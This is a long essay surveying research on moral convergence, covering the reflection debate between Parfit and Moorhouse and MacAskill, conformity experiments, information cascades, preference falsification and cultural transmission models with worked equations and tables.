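Neither man can have reached his view by following the majority. Bentham's case is especially useful because his essay could not have influenced the reformers of the 1960s, who reached a similar conclusion. But they were not wholly independent of him, because many of them had learned from John Stuart Mill, whom Bentham had helped to educate, that the law should prevent harm.

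We choose such examples with hindsight, remembering Gregory and Bentham as ahead of their time because later generations came to agree with them. In the *Republic*, Plato argued that women could rule as well as men, which looks far-sighted, but he also argued that rulers should hold their wives and children in common, an idea that later generations did not widely adopt. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh went further than most defenders of slavery and argued that it would benefit white workers too. He also dissented and argued at length, but nobody cites him as evidence of where reasoning leads.

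A fairer test would start with the dissenters rather than the opinions that won. A historian could list every writer of some period whose surviving work rejects a widely accepted practice, then count how many of those practices later generations also rejected. If later generations rejected them more often than practices no one had criticised, that would suggest that solitary thinkers and later societies were responding to the same reasons.

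Gregory's example also shows how people can draw different conclusions from the same premises. His younger contemporary Augustine also believed that God had not created human beings to be slaves, but he explained slavery as a punishment for sin and told slaves to serve their masters willingly. Augustine thought there was a relevant difference between the world as God made it and the world after the Fall.

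Good arguments can also have little effect for a very long time. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* answers the claim that Singer's work helped start the animal rights movement by pointing out that animals already had many advocates thousands of years ago. If similar arguments failed then and succeeded later, something besides the arguments must have changed. The arguments can still matter, since people may need both an argument and circumstances in which accepting it doesn't demand too much of them.

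### Whether more reflection would bring people together

People reason briefly, with poor information and a bias toward their own interests. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that they would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, carefully considered the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He also tried to show that the best versions of Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist ethics, which are usually regarded as rivals, support the same principles. He compared their followers to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

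Parfit's claim is hard to test because it applies only to people free of distorting influences. Self-interest is a clear example of such an influence, and we can often detect it without knowing who is right. But if we call an upbringing distorting only because it leads people to conclusions we reject, we guarantee agreement by disqualifying everyone who disagrees. The claim is substantial only if we can identify the distortions before we look at the conclusions.

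Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect much less agreement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they argue that present agreement is a poor guide to what people would think after long reflection. People with different ultimate values all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly, they may stop agreeing. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want both favour curing disease today, but with enough power they might create very different lives.

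People also have reasons to fit in, because those with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the Mormon Church, whose president announced in 1890, under heavy pressure from the United States government, that God had told him to end polygamy. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy.

People have hardly begun to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. The walkers are still close together, but they will be far apart if they carry on for a hundred miles.

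A simple model shows what this comparison assumes. In the model, moral views lie along a line, and each round of reflection moves a person one unit to the left or right at random. The typical distance between two people who started together is √(2*n*) after *n* rounds, or about 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. If each round also brings them a tenth of the way back towards the same fixed point, the typical distance between them never rises above about 3.2 units. Even a weak pull towards a shared point keeps people together, so Parfit's disagreement with Moorhouse and MacAskill is about whether reflection contains such a pull.

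Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that private reflection would lead people to the same moral views if antirealism is true. Ethics has many "free parameters", questions that reflection alone might let people answer in a wide range of ways. Two people who agree that only pleasure and pain matter must still decide which experiences are best and what sort of brain or machine would produce them most efficiently. People with broader values must also decide how to trade one good against another. The method of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give to intuitions and how much to simplicity. If two people had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, independently, they would agree on all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

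They think that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to agree in their moral beliefs, but not necessarily in their motivations. The true morality might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs do not motivate people by themselves, people could accept it and carry on as before. If such beliefs do motivate, people who suspected what they would learn might prefer not to find out. Powerful AI advisers would not solve this problem, because people could choose to ask them only how to achieve the aims they already have.

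According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, convergence among many kinds of mind and hardly any convergence at all are both more likely than the outcome many people expect, in which humans converge with each other after enough reflection but AIs and aliens do not. They argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same answers on all the free parameters. Human convergence would require something outside those preferences, such as arguments that are much stronger for the true morality than for its rivals, and this might work on other minds too.

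Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion depends on how much agreement they require. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to want almost exactly the same long-term future, and a small difference about the nature of pleasure could matter enormously to that. Most moral convergence in human history has been much less exact. People can agree that slavery and torture are wrong while disagreeing about nearly everything on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list. A shared human dislike of suffering might be enough to produce that kind of agreement, but it would have no effect on a mind that lacked it.

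## Conformity to the people around us

When people think about a moral question, they usually already know what their friends, relatives and colleagues think. Conformity means shifting one's stated or actual view towards theirs. In principle, it could bring a whole society to agree even if hardly anyone had weighed the arguments.

Suppose Maria, who has just started a new job, thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages in secret. Her five colleagues all say there is nothing wrong with it. Maria may suspect that they have thought of something she has missed. She may also worry that they will find her prim if she objects. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished these two pressures in 1955. Maria is under informational influence if she takes her colleagues' views as evidence of what is true, and under normative influence if she goes along to be accepted or to avoid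 punishment.

If the influence is informational, Maria changes her mind and still holds the new view when she gets home. If it is normative, she agrees with her colleagues over lunch but complains about them to her sister that evening. But she can come to believe what she at first only pretended to accept. After agreeing aloud, she may look for reasons to justify what she said and stop raising the question with people who would disagree. To track her opinion, an experimenter would have to ask for it before the lunch, during it, and again in private some weeks later, and few experimenters have done all three.

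### Lights and lines

Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, which Hassan uses to illustrate the fear of dissent, relied on an illusion in which a small fixed light in a dark room seems to move because the viewer has nothing to compare its position with. In each session, Sherif asked people for a hundred estimates of how far it moved. People who judged alone each settled on their own range, and these differed a good deal. When two or three people called out their estimates in the same room, their ranges converged, though different groups settled on different ranges.

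People in Sherif's groups seem to have used each other's estimates as information about something they could not judge well by themselves. Fear of standing out is probably not the main explanation, because when Sherif later tested members alone, they kept to their group's range, and most said that the others had not influenced them. John Rohrer and colleagues reported in 1954 that people still kept to their group's range a year later. Their agreement was sincere and lasting, even though the movement they were estimating never happened. So holding a view in private, long after the group has gone, does not show that someone reasoned their way to it.

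In the 1950s Solomon Asch showed groups of students a line and asked them to say aloud which of three other lines had the same length. All but one of the students in each group worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. The 123 subjects gave a wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of those rounds, while people who judged alone made almost no mistakes. About a quarter of the subjects never gave in.

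Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards. Many who had gone along with the group said they had assumed they must be misreading the lines, and others said they had not wanted to seem different. A few seemed unaware that they had given wrong answers. Both kinds of influence therefore affected Asch's subjects. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them by seating people in booths, where they answered anonymously by pressing a button. These people followed the group less than people who sat face to face, but they still made more mistakes than people who judged alone.

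*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with 202 students. Each sat with five assistants posing as fellow students. When the assistants gave a wrong answer, the real subjects also gave a wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. An earlier review of 44 close replications found an average of 25 per cent.

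Franzen and Mader then asked five political questions, which have no correct answer. The assistants gave one set of answers to about half of the subjects and the opposite set to the rest. When the assistants said yes to giving trade unions more power, 72 per cent of the subjects also said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the assistants said no. Unless some people deliberately contradicted the group, 29 per cent would have said yes in either case, 28 per cent would have said no in either case, and the remaining 43 per cent would have given the group's answer. Across the five questions, the share who would have followed the group averaged 38 per cent.

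Franzen and Mader report no later private answers, so the students may have kept their old opinions. The questions were also mild, and many of the students had perhaps given them little thought. In the 1950s, Richard Crutchfield used a stronger statement, that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19 per cent agreed. Of 50 who believed that others had agreed, 58 per cent did, even though their answers were anonymous.

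### Conformity about right and wrong

Kundu and Cummins applied Asch's method to moral dilemmas in 2013. Participants judged whether an act was permissible, either alone or after several confederates who usually gave the less common answer. People in the groups found acts more permissible when the confederates approved and less permissible when they objected.

Paruzel-Czachura (2024) and two colleagues ran a similar experiment over Zoom with 120 adults in Poland. Some answered alone, and others answered after four actors who posed as participants. Nobody who answered alone thought that a doctor may kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, but 15 per cent said so after the actors had. In another dilemma, 78 per cent of those who answered alone would break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing, compared with 62 per cent of those who answered after the actors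 had objected. Answers shifted by an average of about 14 percentage points across the eight test dilemmas, although the shift was statistically significant in only four.

These figures cover only what people said in front of the actors. The researchers did not ask for anyone's opinion beforehand or in private afterwards, so some participants may have been too embarrassed to contradict four strangers. Other experiments suggest that embarrassment plays a part. *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment* (Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova, 2012) found that people conformed about moral norms especially when they strongly felt the presence of others. According to Paruzel-Czachura, the effect disappeared when participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own. *An Asymmetric Effect* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the presence of another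 person, even one who expressed no opinion, made people more inclined towards deontological judgments, such as refusing to sacrifice one person for several.

People conform even to strangers they will never meet. In 2017 Kelly and colleagues asked 592 people online to rate one of two stories on a scale from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). In one story, a family eats its dead dog. In the other, passengers on a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an injured man. People who read that 58 earlier participants had condemned the family's behaviour rated it 7.1 on average, while people who read that 58 had found it acceptable rated it 5.8. For the lifeboat, the averages were 6.1 and 4.8. The answers were anonymous, so participants had little reason to fear disapproval.

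Kelly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with about 1,000 new people and added a comment to every count. Some participants read an argument, for example that the passengers had no right to judge who should be thrown off. Others read an outburst that called the passengers barbaric. The arguments moved the average rating about one point towards the reported opinion in both stories, while the outbursts moved it by 0.3 points in one and 0.1 in the other. In the first experiment, the counts alone had moved it by about 0.6 points. Although the two experiments used different people, the results suggest that an opinion can lose influence when its holders seem to have no good reason for it. The researchers did not compare sound arguments with unsound ones or ask the participants again later.

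People may also follow some moral majorities more readily than others. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave two samples, of 91 and 392 people, ten trolley dilemmas with invented figures for how earlier participants had answered. People strongly followed majorities that refused to sacrifice one person to save several, but hardly followed those that favoured it. Bostyn and Roets suggest that people do not want to look like consequentialists. This fits earlier findings, described by Everett, Faber and colleagues in *The costs of being consequentialist*, that people trust someone more who refuses to harm one person for the sake of many.

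According to that explanation, the participants adjusted their answers to make a good impression. Nobody knows whether they did, because Bostyn and Roets measured judgments only after people had seen the figures, as Hennig and Rebholz point out in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*.

Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, found the opposite asymmetry in Russia. In two experiments with a total of 202 people, invented majorities in favour of consequentialist answers raised the number of such answers by about one in twelve, but majorities against them had no detectable effect. Most participants already gave deontological answers, so perhaps they had little room to move further that way. In a third experiment, with 143 people, Fedorov therefore always set the invented majority against the answer that most people gave on their own, and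 participants followed it in both directions.

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) again found Bostyn and Roets's asymmetry, with advice from a single adviser, either a person or an AI system. Both kinds of adviser had about the same effect. Since people have little reason to fear an AI system's disapproval, this suggests informational influence. In one study, people made decisions before receiving any advice and were much less likely to stand by a decision when the advice contradicted it.

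If people everywhere yielded more easily to one kind of majority than to its opposite, conformity alone could push separate societies in the same direction, just as good arguments would. The evidence is too mixed to establish such a general asymmetry, and it comes mostly from artificial dilemmas in which the participants have no stake. In a 2012 study by Nicholas Aramovich and colleagues, people with strong moral convictions against torture resisted a majority that supported it better than people with weaker convictions did.

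### Information cascades

Informational influence can lead a large group to a wrong conclusion even if everyone in it is sensible and nobody is afraid. Suppose the 101 members of a council say in turn whether a local custom is unjust, without giving reasons. Each wants only to be right and has independently formed a private view that has a 60 per cent chance of being correct.

1. The first member says what she privately thinks.
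2. The second agrees if his private view is the same. If it is different, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he goes by his own view.
3. If the first two agree, the third has two opinions to set against her own, so she repeats their verdict whatever she privately thinks.
4. The fourth realises that the third would have agreed in any case. He learns nothing from her and is in the same position as she was, and so are the other 97.

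The first two members are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. Otherwise they disagree, and the third and fourth members are in the same position as the first two were. Eventually the members will almost certainly all start voting the same way, and the council's verdict will be right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent. If all 101 had voted in secret instead, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, as in the jury theorem.

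Economists call it an information cascade when people follow the choices of those before them instead of their own evidence. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch developed the theory in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in the laboratory in 1997. Each participant saw one ball drawn from a hidden urn, and they took turns guessing which of two urns it came from. Cascades formed in about 70 per cent of the rounds in which they could, and some led everyone to the wrong urn.

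A cascade can collapse as easily as it started. After a hundred speakers, the odds that the council's verdict is right are still only 2.25 to 1, the same as after the first two. If a member finds an argument with a four-in-five chance of being right, the odds in her favor are 4 to 1, so she should speak against all the others. An opinion that nearly everyone shares may therefore be much less secure than it looks.

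### Preference falsification

People in a cascade believe what they say, but people can also misrepresent what they want because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

Suppose all ten elders of a village privately oppose a custom, but each will say so only after enough others have. The two boldest need one other objector each, the next needs two, the next three, and so on up to the most timid, who needs nine. Nobody speaks, so a visitor would conclude that the village supports the custom. Then the custom injures the daughter of one of the boldest two, and he speaks out without waiting for anyone. The other bold elder joins him, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have condemned it. Public opinion has reversed, although nobody's moral view has changed.

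Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many participants. A historian with only public statements to go on could mistake such a collapse for sudden, widespread moral insight.

Good experimental evidence shows the same thing on a moral question. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia about whether women should be able to work outside the home. In private, the great majority said yes, but most of them underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the men who were not told. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

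An anonymous poll can reveal preference falsification, as this one did, but not a cascade, because people in a cascade would give the same answer in private. The two also become harder to distinguish over time. Kuran argues that when people dare not make an argument in public, others stop hearing it and may come to believe sincerely what they at first only pretended to believe.

### The same issues in separate worlds

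An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on early accidents. History happens only once, so nobody can check directly whether today's moral opinions would have won if a few early events had gone differently. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, came about as close as anyone has to rerunning history with people.

The researchers recruited 4,581 people in the United States, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments. In each experiment, they randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds", and no participant knew that the other worlds existed. Participants agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers, great books and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had pretested the statements to find ones on which people had few settled opinions. In two of the ten worlds,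 people answered without knowing what anyone else had said. In the other eight, they could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, and their answers updated what the next person saw.

In the first experiment, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without influence. In the eight worlds with influence, the average gap between them was more than twice as large, and they took opposite sides on seemingly unrelated matters. Each party's package of opinions differed from world to world, though an observer of only one world might have looked for deep values behind it. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For any two of the eight worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on a given statement was 49 per cent.

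Much depended on who happened to answer first. The split between the parties among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who came later. The split in the worlds without influence, which reflects how much each statement appealed to each party on its own, correlated with that later split at only 0.18. The first ten people therefore accounted for about 45 per cent of the later variation, and the statements' own appeal for about 3 per cent.

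Comparisons of real societies cannot provide this kind of evidence, because countries that reach different moral views may have started with different religions, economies or needs. Macy's worlds started with the same statements and the same mix of people, so only chance and social influence could make them differ so much. If all eight worlds had ended up on the same side, the result would have been just as informative, because it would have suggested that people were responding to the statements themselves.

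But Macy and colleagues chose issues that people had almost no prior feelings about, and they reminded participants of their party with every question. They found that a statement's own appeal, if strong enough, could steer a cascade, and most people feel much more strongly about cruelty than about robot lawyers. The experiment was also about which side each of two rival parties took, whereas moral convergence would require both parties to take the same side.

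The participants also didn't hear any arguments. According to Strimling and Eriksson's theory, arguments about harm and fairness appeal to more people than opposing arguments do, which predicts that the worlds would have ended up more alike if participants had debated the statements. Macy and colleagues expect that conversation would have made social influence much stronger, which might have driven the worlds further apart. An experiment with separate worlds and real debate on questions people care about could show which effect is larger.

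### Consensus in groups of three

In conversation, people hear reasons and feel pressure at the same time. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied such conversations in live audiences in two countries, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in the other. Each person heard four moral scenarios, including one about abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10, and said how confident they were. Groups of three then had up to two minutes per scenario to agree on a joint rating. Afterwards, each member rated the scenarios again individually.

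Navajas and colleagues found that groups of three tended to agree more often when one member started in the middle, although the tendency was slight in the larger study. For example, a group whose members started at 0, 5 and 10 was more likely to agree than one whose members started at 0, 9 and 10. If people simply gave in to the majority, the second group should have agreed more easily. Agreement was especially likely when the middle member was confident and the other two were less so. The middle member also had the most influence on the joint rating.

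Members of groups that reached a consensus kept some of that agreement afterwards. A person at one extreme later moved towards the person at the other by roughly one point for every three points of difference in where that other person had started. This did not happen in groups that failed to agree. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41 per cent of the debates and less extreme in 42.5 per cent, so discussion did not reliably moderate opinions.

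Navajas and colleagues describe the successful groups as cases of mediation. A mediator can explain each side's reasons to the other, but she can also just propose a number halfway between theirs, and two minutes leaves little time for explanations. If a slaveholder who rated the acceptability of slavery at 10 and an abolitionist who rated it at 0 settled on 5, their agreement would not be evidence that slavery is moderately acceptable.

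In a smaller experiment, recounted by Franzen and Mader, Mallinson and Hatemi studied 58 people's opinions on a local political issue. Of those who read information that contradicted their opinion, 8 per cent changed their minds, compared with 38 per cent of those who discussed the issue in a group for 30 to 45 minutes. The others in the group may have answered each person's particular doubts, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, or people may have found it unpleasant to keep disagreeing face to face, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

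### When it is reasonable to follow others

A good reasoner takes other people's opinions into account, so conformity is not always a rival to reasoning. If Maria's five colleagues had each thought hard about privacy between partners and independently concluded that she was wrong, their agreement would be evidence that she was, and she would be foolish to give it no weight. Someone who never deferred to anyone would have to assume that her judgment was better than everyone else's.

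People seem to follow others partly to be right. Baron and colleagues had 90 people answer questions as eyewitnesses alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. According to Franzen and Mader, the chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Both results make sense if people rely on others more when they cannot trust their own eyes. The experiment was small, and later ones have given conflicting results. But most moral dilemmas are hard, so much moral conformity may be an honest attempt to be right.

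This is a good defence of the people who conform, but it does not make their agreement better evidence. Every member of the imaginary council reasoned correctly from what she knew, and the verdict of all 101 was still worth no more as evidence than the opinions of two.

Deference doesn't weaken the evidence as long as an observer can tell who judged independently and who followed. Suppose ten people in a village of a hundred examine a moral question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they split seven to three. The other 90 sensibly adopt the majority's view. The ten judgments favour that view by odds of about 5 to 1, and they still do after the others adopt it. But an observer who sees only the final count of 97 to 3, and assumes everyone judged independently, would put the odds at more than a quadrillion to one.

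Followers can add something of their own by choosing carefully whom to follow, as the exam student did when he considered whether Beth was good at logic before copying her answer. In *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* (2019), McAuliffe and McCullough argue that how well people reason about morality determines whose disagreement we should take as seriously as our own view. The order in which people speak also matters. The council would have done far better if its members had written down their own views before hearing anyone else's, and they could still have deferred to the result.

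Some philosophers think deference is less suitable for morality than for other subjects. Alison Hills argues that a person can learn from someone else that an act is wrong without understanding why, and that this understanding is important in its own right. It also helps people judge new cases. A man who opposes slavery only because his neighbours do may be as sincere as they are. But if a planter offers him labourers who are legally free yet can never pay off their debts, he will have to ask his neighbours whether that is wrong too.

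## How moral views pass between generations and societies

Cultural transmission is the passing on of beliefs and norms through teaching, imitation and upbringing rather than genes. Maria, for example, thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages. She probably picked up this view from her parents, her school friends or someone she admired, and she may one day teach it to her own children. A slight tendency to learn from some people more than others may make little difference to Maria, but over many generations it can determine what nearly everyone in a society believes.

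### Parents, peers and prestige

In 1981 Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published mathematical models of how culture spreads. *Model 6*, from an online tutorial by the cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi, follows their distinction between vertical transmission, from parents to children, and horizontal transmission, between peers. Children also learn from teachers, priests and other adults.

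If children copied only their parents, and parents on both sides of a moral question had equally large families, the share of people holding each view would never change. If 30 per cent of adults approved of duelling, 30 per cent of their children would too. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) points out that opinion also changes faster when one person teaches many. A popular preacher who speaks to 3,000 people in a morning can spread his view of duelling much faster than a father who raises three sons over twenty years.

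People often choose whom to copy by fame, age or success, regardless of the merits of the view they adopt. *Model 4* treats this as an indirect bias, because learners favour certain people and adopt beliefs only because those people hold them. *Formalising prestige bias* contrasts it with a bias towards the thing itself, such as preferring large tennis rackets no matter who owns them. Similarly, a man might give up duelling because it leaves widows, which is a feature of duelling, or because dukes no longer do it, which is prestige bias.

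Copying successful people can be sensible, since they may have succeeded through good judgment. But a tennis champion's skill doesn't show that her views on marriage are sound. People can also be drawn to a view by its content, though not necessarily for good reasons. Psychologists have found that people more readily pass on material that stirs emotion or fits gender stereotypes.

### Approval and disapproval

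Adults help children work out what to copy by praising and scolding them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as rewards and punishments since early in human history. They pass norms on by making people more or less likely to repeat an act.

Learning only from natural consequences is dangerous and unreliable. A child who finds out about poisonous mushrooms by eating one may not live to use the lesson, and a farmer whose crop fails can't tell whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique. A scolding does little harm and comes at once. People also had good reason to care about approval, because foragers who moved often could carry few possessions, and a good reputation may have been the most valuable thing they had. On this account, norms could have started to spread before people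 had complex language or had evolved any inborn capacity specifically for learning norms.

The account requires that the people who scold and the people they scold share at least some interests. A father has no reason to teach his son to farm badly, but a master has a strong reason to teach a slave that running away is wicked. Approval and disapproval can pass on either lesson, and a child can learn to feel guilty about an act years before anyone gives her a reason against it. A bad rule about which mushrooms are safe to eat will sooner or later make the people who follow it ill, whereas a bad moral rule may hurt only people whose complaints are ignored.

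### How conformity changes a population

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out what conformity would do to a population over many generations. Mesoudi derives their equation in *Model 5*.

Suppose there are two rival moral views, A and B, and each member of a new generation meets three randomly chosen members of the old one. If all three hold A, she adopts A. If two of them do and she copies one of the three at random, she has a two-thirds chance of adopting A. A conformist gives the majority extra weight, so her chance is 2/3 + *D*/3. If only one of the three holds A, her chance is 1/3 − *D*/3. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

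*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

- *p* is the share of the old generation that holds A, and *p*′ is the share of the new one.
- *D* is the strength of conformity. At 0 people copy at random, and at 1 they always adopt the majority view among the three people they meet.
- *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees.
- 2*p* − 1 is positive when most people hold A and negative when most hold B, so it sets the direction of change.

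If *D* is 0.3 and 60 per cent of people hold A, about 216 of 1,000 newcomers meet three supporters of A, and all of them adopt it. Another 432 meet two supporters, and about 331 of these adopt A. Of the 288 who meet one, about 67 adopt it. In total, about 614 newcomers adopt A, or 61.4 per cent, whereas random copying would have left the figure at 60 per cent. The equation gives the same result: 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.6144. If 40 per cent of people hold A at the start, the last factor is −0.2 and A falls to 38.6 per cent.

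| Generation | A starts at 60% | A starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| 15 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

The starting majority wins whatever its view is, because the equation has no term for a view's merits. A could be the belief that slavery is wrong or that it is right. Only an exact 50–50 split would last, and in a real population chance would soon tip it.

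If the two columns represent two societies, the societies began 20 percentage points apart and were almost 98 points apart after 20 generations. Conformity makes the members of each society more alike while making the societies more different, which is why Boyd and Richerson used it to explain how local traditions survive even when many people migrate. Conformity can therefore produce moral convergence between societies only if most people in each already lean the same way, or if people in different societies start copying the same role models.

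Conformity has a narrower meaning here than in experiments like Asch's. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that when 60 per cent of people hold a view, someone conforms only if her probability of adopting it is higher than 60 per cent. If it is even slightly higher for people in general, the majority view eventually takes over. According to *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, only this kind of conformity automatically keeps groups uniform and different from each other. Mesoudi cites experiments in which people did conform in this sense, but *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports that people in an everyday setting did not. *D* may therefore often be close to zero, in which case majorities have much less power than in the table.

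### When a better-supported view can win

Suppose the arguments for A are better than the arguments for B, and some people notice. Let *s* be the chance that a person who holds B will switch on meeting someone who holds A. When *s* and *D* are small, we can simply add this effect to the effect of conformity:

*p*′ = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)[*s* + *D*(2*p* − 1)].

A now gains ground whenever the part in square brackets is positive, which means whenever *p* is greater than ½(1 − *s*/*D*). With *D* at 0.3, the better-supported view needs the following starting share:

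| *s* | A spreads if it starts above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.03 | 45% |
| 0.06 | 40% |
| 0.15 | 25% |
| 0.27 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0% |

With *s* at 0.06, A rises from 45 per cent to 45.7 in one generation and keeps spreading until everyone holds it. If it starts at 35 per cent, it falls to 34.3 and eventually disappears, although the arguments for it are just as good. New moral views usually start with a handful of people, and a view held by 1 per cent of the population can spread only if *s* is above 0.294, which is almost as strong as conformity.

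A small minority has better prospects if conformity is weak. With *D* at 0.05, an *s* of 0.06 is enough for A to win from any starting share. A minority also has better prospects if its members live close together. A view held by 1 per cent of a country may be the majority view in one congregation, where conformity will favour it. In 1776, when slavery was legal in all thirteen American colonies, the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia forbade its members to own slaves.

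The equation doesn't show why people prefer A. It would work equally well if A were only more flattering or easier to remember, or if it had the kind of argument advantage that Strimling and Eriksson describe. But when societies with opposite majorities move towards the same view without copying one another, something about that view must be outweighing conformity.

### Changed minds and new generations

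In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, as Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. Some of the law's supporters may have changed their minds. Others died, and younger people who had never supported it took their place, a process sociologists call cohort replacement.

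Cohort replacement can change a society's opinion quickly even if no adult changes their mind. Suppose that 2 per cent of adults die each year and an equal number of people turn 18. If 30 per cent of those who die support a particular right, compared with 80 per cent of the new adults, support will rise by one percentage point a year, or 20 points in two decades.

To find out how often adults change their minds for good, Kiley and Vaisey used surveys from 2006 to 2014 that interviewed the same people three times over four years. If someone changes their mind and keeps the new view, their second answer will predict the third better than the first does. The two earlier answers will predict the third equally well if the person has a settled view and only wavers occasionally.

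One of the 183 items tested was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been errors or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again at the third interview. In fact 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample.

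Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 per cent of the items. On most items, less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5 per cent. Most views on gender, race and family seemed to be settled by age 18.

Gay rights were an exception, with all six questions showing lasting change among adults and the question on same-sex marriage among the clearest cases. Support for legal marijuana was also growing quickly, but mainly through cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey attribute the difference to the attention gay rights received in those years, when Barack Obama and other Democratic leaders endorsed same-sex marriage and some Republican leaders began to support it. Adults were therefore hearing more arguments about fairness while prestigious people were changing sides, and the survey cannot separate the two influences.

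Lasting changes were also more common in social behaviour, such as churchgoing, than in private attitudes. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that friends and institutions may do more to sustain a change than the wish to be consistent does. That would weaken the case for Campbell and Kumar's theory of moral reasoning, which depends on people's dislike of inconsistency.

These figures probably understate how much adults change. The method cannot detect a shift in which everyone moves equally in the same direction, and errors in recording answers make lasting change harder to see. Small changes can also add up. If 1 per cent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, about 15 per cent would have done so after three decades. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six longer-running panels, points to growing evidence that adults'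 attitudes and values change after major life transitions.

Cohort replacement suggests that upbringing matters a great deal, because it means that most people form their moral views early and keep them. It does not show that they formed those views without reasons. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth prevails more because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it than because the opponents are persuaded. Yet there were good reasons to accept quantum theory. A 15-year-old who hears both sides of an argument about same-sex marriage may weigh them better than her grandfather, who has defended one side for fifty years.

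Upbringing alone also can't explain why each generation differs from the one that raised it. Young people might have been led away from their parents' views by an argument, a teacher, a television series or a friend who came out as gay. Surveys that start at 18 miss most of these influences, and Kiley and Vaisey call for more studies of children and adolescents. Researchers could follow young people from age 12, record which arguments they meet and what their friends believe, and see which better predicts their later views.

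### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that we should trust the values new generations have adopted. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he describes cultural drift as change that neither results from competition between cultures nor follows a pattern evolution built into us. People may like such a change, but they have no particular reason to think it will help their culture survive.

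Hanson's main argument in *Our Big Oops* is that cultures now vary much less, face weaker selection and change faster than they did three hundred years ago. The world then had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease were always close, so a culture that drifted into harmful habits soon lost out to its neighbours. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, he says, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Selection is weaker because peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive, and change is faster because people admire activists who push for large changes in values.

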